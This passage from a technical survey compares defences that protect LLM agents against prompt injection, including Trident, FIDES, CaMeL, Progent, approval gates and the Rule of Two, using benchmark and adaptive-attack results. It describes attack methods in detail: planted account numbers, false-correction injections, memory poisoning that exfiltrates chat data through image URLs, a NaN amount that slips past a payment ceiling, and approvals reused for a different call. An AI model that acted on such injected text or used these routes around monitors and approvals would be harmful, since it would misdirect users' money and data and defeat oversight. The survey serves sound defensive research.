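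The remaining 23% is three of the 13 tasks. In these, false content got through in an action the agent was allowed to take, such as a report it was supposed to write. More argument checks cannot fix this. The low severity of 0.69 may also be misleading, because the rating depends on the tool and not on the content. A false report on the pressure in an oil installation scores 3, the same as a harmless unauthorised file, although an operator might act on the report.

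In the row for human review without a monitor, a person is the only barrier. The reviewer is simulated, with behaviour that is assumed rather than measured in real people, and initially catches 90% of bad requests. At that rate, an attacker who can make 22 requests gets at least one through 90% of the time, even if the reviewer never tires. Automatically refusing every request after the first in a run reduced severe actions from 100% to 17.3%.

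Review worked better behind the strictest monitor, but only when the reviewer checked ordinary actions taken after the agent had read something untrusted. Sending the reviewer only the most dangerous actions made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked every dangerous action attempted during an attack.

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran two small open models on the same tasks, with 156 attacked runs for each model and defence. Behind the strictest monitor, Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs, and the action went through in 1.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. Every successful attack involved the same task, a false pressure report. The monitor determined which attacks could succeed, but the model's behaviour still affected how often they did. With no attacker present, the monitor also raised the smaller model's task completion from 50%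 to 71% by blocking the model's unauthorised calls.

These runs contradicted the simulation's assumption that a detector becomes less effective as an attacker keeps trying. Marked text and a detector stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks did not adapt to the detector, so a determined attacker might do better.

The test's design partly guarantees the strictest monitor's results, because the monitor's permissions match the list the scoring program uses to decide what is authorised. In practice, someone has to write those permissions and will miss some. When each of the monitor's rules had a 20% chance of being absent, the average severity rose from 0.69 to 1.62. The monitor also has no good way to handle a legitimate value from an untrusted source, such as the amount on the caterer's invoice. Trident's sealed handles and capped templates address this problem.

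### The labels that remain

Neither of Trident's theorems assumes that a language model behaves well, but they give weaker guarantees against a malicious model than against a misled one. A malicious policy-writing model could write a task ceiling that permits everything the root policy permits. A malicious planner could pick the worst permitted trace without any planted text, because the bound of 2^(β+σ) applies to the person who wrote the email, not to the planner. If both models worked against the user, only the root policy would protect the task. In the caterer example, that policy would let the agent send the attendee list to everyone in the company.

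*Trident* still depends on source labels. Every source starts as untrusted, so the body of Jane's email stays sealed even though Jane is a colleague. But an administrator can declare a whole source trusted, such as the user's calendar, and its text then goes straight to the planner without being counted by the meter. If the calendar accepts invitations from strangers, an attacker's text reaches the planner in full. The bound on traces no longer applies to that text, although the root policy still limits the calls.

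A wrong label does less damage when another defence works without it. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a human reviewer steps in when the system marks a session as having read untrusted data. When that marking failed completely, the average severity returned to 0.69, the level of the strictest monitor alone, because the monitor did not use the mark. Trident's payment rule has no second check on the vendor records. If an attacker has changed the caterer's account number there, the template accepts it as trusted and the money goes to the attacker. *Agenra* acknowledges the same problem with a compromised directory, which can supply a wrong address even when the monitor applies its lookup rule correctly.

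## Can a defence do without labels on data?

Even Trident relies on correct source labels, but some simpler defences never record where a value came from. Instead, they remove one of the agent's abilities, fix its actions in advance, or check each action against a record that the model cannot write to. These designs need far fewer labels than FIDES or CaMeL, but in nearly every case somebody still has to decide which channel carries the user's authority.

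### Removing a capability

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out.

If any one of these capabilities is missing, the theft fails, and a designer can check this from the list of tools without tracking individual values. In practice, the ability to send data out is hard to remove, because loading an image or showing the user a link can also do it. Users can also accidentally combine these capabilities when they connect tools from different makers. Even a single tool may provide them all. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

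The trifecta covers only stolen data, and the attacker's line about new bank details steals money instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

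An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example through human approval. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers harms that the trifecta leaves out.

To pay the caterer's invoice, the agent needs all three properties. Without A, it cannot read the email, so the worker has to type in the vendor and amount. Without B, it cannot access the team account. Without C, it can only draft the payment for the worker to make, and the draft may contain the attacker's account number.

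Meta also suggests milder restrictions. An email assistant could keep B and C if it reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. A coding agent could filter its data by who wrote it. Both restrictions in effect label data by its source, and they can fail in the same way as other labels. Jane is a trustworthy sender, so the assistant would read her email even with the attacker's line in it.

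Long-term memory creates another difficulty, because the rule applies to one session at a time and a poisoned note saved in one session can reach a later session. The designer must either treat every session that loads memory as having property A or label the notes.

Meta allows some changes to an agent's capabilities within a session. For example, an agent could browse the web while it holds no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. As in Dongol's analysis of revoked tools, this switch comes too late if the agent already holds private data.

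### Fixing the agent's actions in advance

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the strict principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. Two of these are the dual-model design and CaMeL's approach, and some of the others don't need to track values.

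In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. For the invoice, a developer could offer the action "pay this vendor this amount, using the account on file". The email cannot influence the agent because no model reads it. But the worker has to read the email, pick out the vendor and amount, and deal with the caterer's other requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly object that a file assistant built this way loses most of the benefit of a language model.

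In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any tool results. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can change the body of that email, but it cannot change the recipient or add a second email.

The attacker can still influence any argument that the plan leaves open. If the plan for the invoice is "read the email, pay the caterer, reply to Jane", the model fills in the account number after reading the email, and may use the attacker's. If the plan takes the account number directly from the vendor records, the planted number can't affect the payment. According to *Trident*, plan-first designs block both attacks in the email, but this holds for the payment only if the plan or a policy also controls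 where the account number comes from. CaMeL, for example, checks this with its tags.

Limiting an agent to tools chosen in advance is not enough either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

A third pattern, map-reduce, suits jobs with many similar documents. To collect this month's invoices for the accounts department, the agent gives each file to a separate model, which can answer only yes or no. An attacker's file can trick the model into answering yes, so that the agent forwards it as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same. The file cannot make the agent open or send other files. The accounts department still has to decide which invoices to pay.

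How much these limits matter depends on what users ask the agent to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, which is reasonable for a request like "tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday next week". Trident's designers built their benchmark around requests where that choice does depend on untrusted data, because the user asks the agent to take care of whatever an email contains.

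### Checking a record that the model cannot write

Another approach lets the model read and propose anything. Before a risky call runs, ordinary code checks for a confirmation that the platform stored when the user approved the action. PPMF, the memory firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, takes confirmations from events in the user interface, not from text, so a planted sentence claiming that the user has already confirmed a payment has no effect.

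Fixed rules on a tool's arguments can add a second check, such as a list of accounts that may receive payments. In the case of the caterer's invoice, a payment to the attacker's account would be blocked because the account isn't on the list, even if the worker approved the payment by mistake. The genuine payment would need both the worker's confirmation and an account on the list.

Yin compared this combination with a more common pair of defences, a warning in the prompt plus a filter for words such as "transfer" and "delete". The test had 50 scenarios, 30 malicious and 20 legitimate. In each, the agent stored some outside content in memory and then received a task that could lead to a risky action. Yin ran every malicious scenario with 12 attack variants and counted an attack as successful only if it changed something, for instance by moving money in a ledger. An adaptive attacker then had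 three rounds to rewrite the text after seeing why a defence had blocked it.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | not reported | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Warning and keyword filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
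| Argument rules | 6.7% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate and argument rules | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both combinations stopped every attack. With the warning, the model proposed the attacker's call in about a fifth of cases but left its arguments incomplete, so the calls had no effect. With the confirmation gate, the model proposed a complete call in about half of cases, and the gate refused each one. The warning therefore depends on how a particular model behaves, unlike the gate, which relies on a record that the attacker cannot reach.

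The keyword filter and the argument rules got worse as the attacker learned. After seven rounds, 83.3% of attacks had got past the filter and 30.0% had got past the rules. The attacks that got past the rules used arguments that the rules permitted.

The perfect score for legitimate actions does not show how often a real user would have to approve a risky action, or how often they would approve the wrong one. The gate would have blocked any risky action without a confirmation, so the legitimate cases must have come with one already on record. The test was also small, and Yin, working alone, built both the scenarios and the defences. Yin used mainly one model, although a second model gave the same pattern.

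### The same defences on AgentDojo

Yin also ran the two combinations on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacked runs for each defence. Here the gate did not use stored confirmations and allowed transfers only to the six account numbers already in the simulated bank's records. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of runs with the gate, 1.9% with the warning and 4.3% with no defence. The agent completed 79.7% of the users' tasks with the gate, 87.7% with the warning and 86.6% with no defence. The warning had stopped all legitimate work in Yin's own scenarios, but it did not reduce task completion here.

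The three attacks that got past the gate all changed the user's password. The rules checked recipients, and a password change has none. Yin also found that the rules never checked emails, because AgentDojo's names for recipient fields were not on Yin's list. Fixed rules protect only the actions and fields their author included.

A list of approved values does not work when the same value is legitimate in one run and part of an attack in another. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a new landlord, whose account number is the same one that the attacker uses in other runs. Including the number on the list lets those attacks through, but leaving it off prevents the agent from paying the rent. A system with labels could accept the number when it comes from the user's message and refuse it when it comes from a tool result.

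The gate made no significant difference to attack success on AgentDojo's travel, office and Slack tasks, where legitimate recipients are harder to list in advance. For travel, Yin tried a rule that allowed a risky call only if its target appeared in the user's request. The rule stopped the few attacks that had succeeded through tool calls, but the agent completed 66.6% of tasks instead of 76.4%. Only 3 of the 20 travel tasks named their targets in the request. The rule also did little against an attack that only tried to put certain words in the agent's answer.

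### What a confirmation has to cover

A stored confirmation is useful only if it refers to the right action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already tie the code that a payer enters to the amount and the payee, so the code becomes invalid if either changes.

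Many toolkits for building agents do not meet the second condition. Of the eight approval features that Kodathala and colleagues could test for it, three passed, one partly passed, and four let someone change the action after approval.

A compromised agent can also mislead an approver if it writes the description of its own request. In one example, the agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an outsider, but its description mentions only the boss. Kodathala and colleagues showed requests like this to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual call. With the actual call displayed, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test's placeholder text looked suspicious. The study had no human approvers, so it does not show how much a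 better display would help the worker.

Even an exact record of a command can leave out what the command does. In coding agents, for example, an approved command to install a package may start other scripts. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared 111 approval records for coding agents with what then happened. In 40 cases, the record's explicit fields left out at least one type of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. Using general knowledge about the commands reduced this to 17 cases, and inspecting the project's files reduced it to 13.

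No cleverer rule can fix a record that lacks the necessary information. Let I(b) be everything about request b that the policy can see, and let F be the policy's rule. Then

I(b₁) = I(b₂) ⟹ F(I(b₁)) = F(I(b₂))

A defence cannot guarantee that it will allow one action and refuse another if both look the same in its record. Suppose a worker approves "run this week's payments" and the agent takes the account numbers from a file. The record looks the same whether the file contains the caterer's account number or an attacker's. An approval that names one account and one amount avoids this problem.

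### Which channel carries the user's authority?

FIDES and CaMeL need a label for every value and must keep it correct through every step. The designs in this section mostly need one decision, made in advance, about which channels can authorise an action. In a plan-first agent, the channel is the user's message. With stored confirmations, it is the approval screen and whatever process maintains the list of permitted accounts. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) generalises this by requiring every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user.

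This is a much smaller problem than labelling every value, but a mistake can do as much harm. Kodathala and colleagues cite an agent that twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The agent accepted confirmations in the same conversation, so the stranger who had requested the reset gave both answers. A plan-first agent has a similar problem with text that the worker pastes into the request.

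Designers also tend to bring labels back when they want more flexibility. *ToolFence* (2026) checks each call separately and marks every argument as coming from the user, a tool or the model. A language model then judges whether to allow the call, so the design depends on both labels and a trusted model. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) sorts arguments by whether the user's request, the record of earlier actions or a safe default supports them.

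Secrets are even harder to protect without labels. A rule that allows email to the caterer's real address does not check whether the message contains the attendee list. FIDES could block a message containing the list because the list's label names its permitted readers. Without the label, the worker would have to notice the list in the text before approving the message.

A defence can sometimes do without labels. A shop's chatbot that only gives opening hours and links to help pages doesn't need to know who is asking, because anyone can safely request anything it can do. Once it can cancel orders, it has to check whose order it is. An agent that only summarises email doesn't need authority to act either, but the user may then pay money into an attacker's account whose number appears in the summary.

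Delegation is the hardest case. When the worker asks the agent to handle the requests in the caterer's email, they deliberately give some authority to text that outsiders wrote. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* would treat actions that follow from such text as authorised within the scope the user delegated. But the email contains text from Jane, the caterer and the attacker, and knowing that the worker made the request does not show whose instructions it covers.

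## How do the designs compare in tests, and what do they cost?

In some tasks, such as handling the caterer's email, part of the agent's plan depends on what it reads. How practical a defence looks in a test depends on how many of these tasks the test includes. Most published results come from AgentDojo, which has few of them.

### What AgentDojo leaves out

A typical AgentDojo request is to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. *Trident* notes that only 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks are data-dependent, meaning that what the agent reads legitimately determines what it does next. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion and finds only six that require the agent to revise its plan.

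A design that fixes the plan early can therefore score well on AgentDojo without replanning. Li and colleagues add that outside text in such benchmarks rarely contains helpful instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction in it. On a real checkout page, however, an agent that ignores an instruction to log in first cannot buy anything.

Trident's designers built a benchmark called ReplanInject to test the opposite case. It has 45 tasks (21 in banking, 14 in an office suite, 6 in Slack and 4 in travel), which use AgentDojo's tools in a new fictional company. The tasks differ in how much the user leaves to the content:

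- In 2 tasks, the request names every action. These serve as controls.
- In 22 tasks, the request names the action, and the content settles a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed.
- In 18 tasks, the content decides which actions to take and how many. The caterer's email is an example.
- In 3 tasks, the user just points the agent to a message or file and leaves everything else to its contents.

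In 43 of the 45 tasks, part of the agent's plan depends on untrusted content, which also contains the injection. Each task has two attacker goals, each tried with four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs. The researchers ran the whole set three times.

### The scores

The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task, the share in which the attacker succeeded, and the average number of approval requests per run. The researchers granted every request, so the attack figures are the worst case for any user.

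| Defence | GPT-4.1: completed | GPT-4.1: attacks succeeded | GPT-4.1: requests | Sonnet 4.5: completed | Sonnet 4.5: attacks succeeded | Sonnet 4.5: requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | none | 58.9% | 12.9% | none |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | none | 8.8% | 0.0% | none |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 2.09 | 55.7% | 7.0% | 1.17 |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | none | 3.3% | 0.0% | none |
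| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 1.19 | 75.2% | 6.0% | 1.46 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 | 64.4% | 3.4% | 1.18 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped almost every attack but completed at most a tenth of the tasks. The same experiments also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed the task in 46.4% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and 50.8% with Sonnet 4.5, so how usable it looks depends heavily on the benchmark.

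CaMeL's failures on ReplanInject were mostly false alarms. With GPT-4.1, it completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs, counting those with and without attacks. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract a value. FIDES fails tasks for a related reason. Its planner usually has to read untrusted data before it can choose the next call.

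Progent completes more tasks because its planner reads everything, but injections widened its rules when every policy update was approved. Attacks still succeeded in 11.9% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 5.8% with Sonnet 4.5 when a simulated user rejected any request that named the attacker's target. With Sonnet 4.5, Progent completed slightly fewer tasks than an agent with no defence.

The same careful user reduced successful attacks to zero for both Trident and FIDES with approvals. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed clearly more tasks than Trident. Its lead came entirely from the 18 tasks in which the content determines the actions. On the other 27 tasks, Trident completed 89.5% of attacked runs and FIDES 88.6%, which implies that FIDES completed about 55% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks and Trident about 27%.

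FIDES gets this advantage by letting its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, which happened in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Sonnet 4.5. After that, the user's review was the only check on a consequential call, whereas in Trident an approved call must still satisfy the administrator's root policy. FIDES also asked for approval about twice per run on those 18 tasks. If the user allows only one approval per run, Trident is slightly ahead with Sonnet 4.5, at 57.3% to 54.7%.

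The researchers read 48 of Trident's failed runs and found only one that failed because the agent needed text that Trident keeps hidden. In 27, the planner picked the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the quarantined model answered wrongly or the planner stopped early. A better model might fix many of these errors.

### How much weight the comparison bears

Trident's designers built this benchmark, chose the designs to compare with Trident and wrote its root policies by hand. For CaMeL and Progent, they used the policies that those systems' designers had written for AgentDojo. But Trident's hand-written policies explain little of its score. With GPT-4.1, replacing them with generic policies derived from a list of tools lowered the share of attacked runs that Trident completed from 54.2% to 52.5% and raised the attack success rate from 4.1% to 5.8%.

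The tests also deliberately excluded the latest models, because those resist the kinds of injection used in these benchmarks, and a defence can't show any benefit when every attack already fails. This is a fair way to isolate what a defence adds, but the table gives little indication of how much protection a company would gain by adding Trident to a model from late 2026.

Results on AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks, which Trident's designers did not write, provide some support. Trident completed 52.7% to 64.4% of attacked runs, depending on the model, while CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed 13.7% to 21.9%. Progent completed 50.0% to 76.7% but let through up to 14.4% of attacks.

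CaMeL also did poorly on AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful outside instruction. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model they tried. This may partly be because it lacked the detailed policies it needs for each new setting.

The results for Progent conflict. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDyn without attacks, and agents using two small models completed fewer than 7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tools, an average of 33 per task compared with AgentDojo's 20, which makes it hard for a model to write accurate rules. ReplanInject doesn't test this explanation because it reuses AgentDojo's tools.

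Changing the type of agent can matter even more. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to an agent that types free-form commands into a computer's shell. Neither adapted version measurably improved security, although the paper limits this conclusion to these versions.

### Approvals and the people who give them

Trident required user approval about once per attacked run on ReplanInject. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call. The rest were for actions that the task needed, so a user would learn that approving is nearly always right.

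The results depend heavily on how often users wrongly approve requests. *Trident* estimates that if a user approved one in ten of the requests that showed the attacker's call, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. Real users may do much worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, and 46.1% and 66.8% in the other two conditions. An agent overstepping is different from an attacker planting a payment, but a 40% error rate would raise Trident's estimate to about 2.5% at most, still far below the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 without a defence.

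Many users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

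Companies' methods for reducing the number of permission prompts carry their own risks. Wang and colleagues reviewed how deployed agents ask for permission, and report that every method in production either widens what the agent may do, for example with an "always allow" button, or relies on someone having configured a sandbox correctly. Screening requests by risk is supposed to avoid both problems, but they found no product that uses it.

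### Counting the approvals a defence saves

A reader who compares FIDES with an undefended agent sees a loss of completed tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair. In practice, an agent without such a defence often has to ask the user before every consequential action, while FIDES has to ask only when a call breaks its policy. They propose two measures of autonomy. The first is the task completion rate with at most k requests to the user:

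TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k requests) / (all tasks)

The other measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of requests across the tasks the agent completes. Earlier papers in effect compared the defended agent's TCR@0 with the undefended agent's TCR@∞.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to plan around them. These are their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 and no attacks:

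| Agent | Completed with no requests | Completed with at most one | Completed with no limit | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Same agent, but labels decide when to ask | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The old comparison would show FIDES losing 15 points, at 57.1% against 72.3%. If neither agent may interrupt the user, FIDES instead gains 22 points. Labels therefore have a benefit that a table of completed tasks doesn't show, and it grows when the planner knows the rules.

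Prudentia needs a capable planner. With the older GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without a request, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and made three times as many requests in total as FIDES did.

Some of the saving comes from the fact that, when an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the whole email once instead of approving each job. The email then counts as trusted. If the worker endorsed the caterer's email without spotting the attacker's line, the planner would treat that line as trusted too, and everything that follows would be exposed. The measures assume that the user makes no such mistake.

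On WASP, a test of browser agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and let no attacks through, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. But the user only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so Prudentia never had to read the hostile text to decide what to do.

### Money and time

The extra models make these designs more expensive to run. *Trident* reports that, at list prices, an attacked AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1 cost an average of 1.2 cents with no defence, 2.5 with FIDES, 2.8 with Progent, 3.4 with CaMeL and 11.9 with Trident. On ReplanInject, Trident cost between 10 and 24 cents per run depending on the model. A run took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5.

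The language models take up almost all of that time. The planner's calls took about 60%, the quarantined model's about 20%, and writing the policy about 16%. The monitor and the tools together took less than 6%, so deterministic checking adds little time. Faster models would shorten most of the run, and cheaper ones would lower most of the cost.

Prudentia also costs more to run in exchange for greater autonomy. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues estimate that the agent with labels alone costs 0.4 cents per task, FIDES 1.5 cents and Prudentia 3.9 cents, though they had not tried to optimise these costs. Even 24 cents is trivial compared with the loss from a misdirected invoice, but it adds up for an assistant that sorts thousands of routine emails.

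### Testing against an attacker who adapts

All the figures so far come from attacks written in advance. Testing with such attacks gave badly misleading results for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the evidence for designs that enforce security outside the model is of much the same kind.

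Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on this kind of design, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their paper compares seven systems on eight points, including who makes the final decision, whether the system protects secrets as well as actions, and whether a developer can add it to an existing agent. Most of the systems control actions well but handle secrets and implicit flows less well. Developers can wrap Progent around an agent without changing it, but they have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL or FIDES. They conclude that the main gap is in testing, since nobody has run a standard adaptive test across all these systems.

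They then ran one on Progent. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote the policies. The adaptive attack targeted Progent's weak point by making the harmful action look like a necessary step that the user had already authorised, so that the policy-writing model would allow it. These are the average attack success rates over three runs:

| AgentDojo workplace | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
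|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording meant for the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one template and did not use a program to search for better ones. The test covered only eight user tasks in each workplace, and the office tasks could not test the defence because the small model ignored the injections there even without it. With Progent, the agent finished the user's task in 27.1% of attacked runs, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

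Trident's designers ran more varied adaptive attacks on ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, again granting every approval request. One was AgentVigil, an automated search that they tuned separately against each defence. Another, which they designed against Trident, presents the attacker's value as a correction to something the user asked for, much like the caterer's supposed new bank details. The attack success rates were:

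| Attack | No defence | Progent | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four fixed styles | 68.1% | 33.1% | 4.1% |
| Most effective fixed style | 79.6% | 41.5% | 6.7% |
| AgentVigil | 80.0% | 29.3% | 6.3% |
| False correction | 67.0% | 42.6% | 10.0% |

Progent's rate here is more than ten times the 2.6% that LaunchSafe measured. The two tests used different models, but their tasks also differed. On ReplanInject, the agent often needs new permissions because of what it reads, so the policy-writing model must grant some requests that come from the content. This makes it easier for an attacker to get the model to grant one more.

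Every successful attack on Trident went through an approval request that showed the attacker's call. An attempt to overwhelm the user with requests failed because Trident sent no more of them than usual. The false correction is still worrying because it changes a call that the user expects to approve. A worker waiting to confirm the caterer's payment is probably less suspicious than one who sees an unexplained transfer. The search ran for only ten rounds of three new templates each, and a patient attacker could do more.

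Ma and colleagues did not build Progent, CaMeL or Trident, but their test includes a defence of their own, ROPE. In the test, a strong model rewrites the injection six times, guided only by its past attempts and how often each one worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack's success rate against PIGuard, a filter, from 0.0% to 28.0%. It did not raise the success rate against Progent, which was 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion the most.

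They also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, 63.9% when it left out a detail such as the payee, and 87.5% when it let the content determine the action. With Progent, they succeeded in at most 11% of cases in each group, partly because its policy often allowed only reading when the request named no action. That stops the attack but also keeps the agent from doing the job. Only four of the 57 tasks named no action, so their figures are rough.

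The standard tests are also weak because most of their planted texts are commands, which newer models have learned to ignore. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) instead planted false data in AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.2. With no added defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of cases and false data in 49.1%. Progent reduced the false-data rate to 22.2%, and only a strict version of CaMeL reduced it to zero. A company that tested its agent only with planted commands would therefore miss its vulnerability to false data, such as a false account number on an invoice.

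## What must still be trusted, and what do the proofs cover?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every text an attacker could write, but only if the real system meets the proof's assumptions. A design that takes all language models out of the trusted computing base still depends on the monitor's code, the information that tools give about themselves, the administrator's root policy, the approval channel and the user's judgement.

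### Checking the tool but not the call

All of these designs assume that a monitor checks every call, but common toolkits for building agents may not include one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its specific values, is authorised.

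Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop and gave LangChain's standard code a request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the request because it was well formed. A monitor called ScopeGate refused the same request because the attacker's account was not on a list of allowed accounts that the model cannot change.

Developers can add such a check themselves, so this is a missing default, not a bug. But a developer who assumes the toolkit already does it has no monitor. One researcher audited specific versions of the code, and newer versions may differ. The audit also did not cover any checks on Stripe's own servers.

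The missing check matters more with cheaper models. In a companion test, injections presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the unauthorised call 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

### Failures in the trusted parts

The monitor's code can contain an ordinary bug. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than a ceiling. Most programming languages have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any greater-than comparison with it is false. ScopeGate therefore allowed a payment of NaN. The corrected version allows an amount a only if

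a is finite and 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling

so it refuses anything that it cannot compare. A set of 48 attempted bypasses exposed the bug, and the corrected version refuses all 48.

A monitor also needs accurate information about its tools and sources. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT made public in 2024, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, which sent them to the attacker. Dongol modelled this with a monitor that blocks images after the agent reads a web page but not after it loads its memory. The messages leak even though the monitor applies its rule correctly. They stay private if the monitor also treats memory as untrusted.

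Trident has a similar weakness in its tool descriptions. Its planner and policy-writing model both read them directly, so a hostile description would bypass the sealed handles. Trident rules this out by assuming the attacker cannot modify the tools.

The root policy can permit too much. In *Trident*'s AgentDojo tests, the root policy for Slack let any task open a web page without approval. One of the 909 attacks on the model gpt-oss-120b was an instruction to open a page, and it succeeded. A careful user could not have stopped it, because the monitor did not request approval.

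An approval channel can apply the user's consent to the wrong call, such as when an approval covers a tool instead of an exact call. In Dongol's example, the attacker's message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

Finally, the user can approve an attacker's request by mistake. *Trident* granted every approval request in 4,320 attacked runs on ReplanInject, and 175 attacks succeeded. Of these, 148 came from tasks in which the content decides which actions to take, so the attacker's request looked like part of the task. The approval screen can label an account number as untrusted, but the worker still has to judge whether the caterer really asked for a second payment.

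### What FIDES proves about secrets

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's method of tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of steps on that data. Explicit secrecy requires

d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means that all the public data is the same. In other words, no sequence of calls can copy a secret into a public place.

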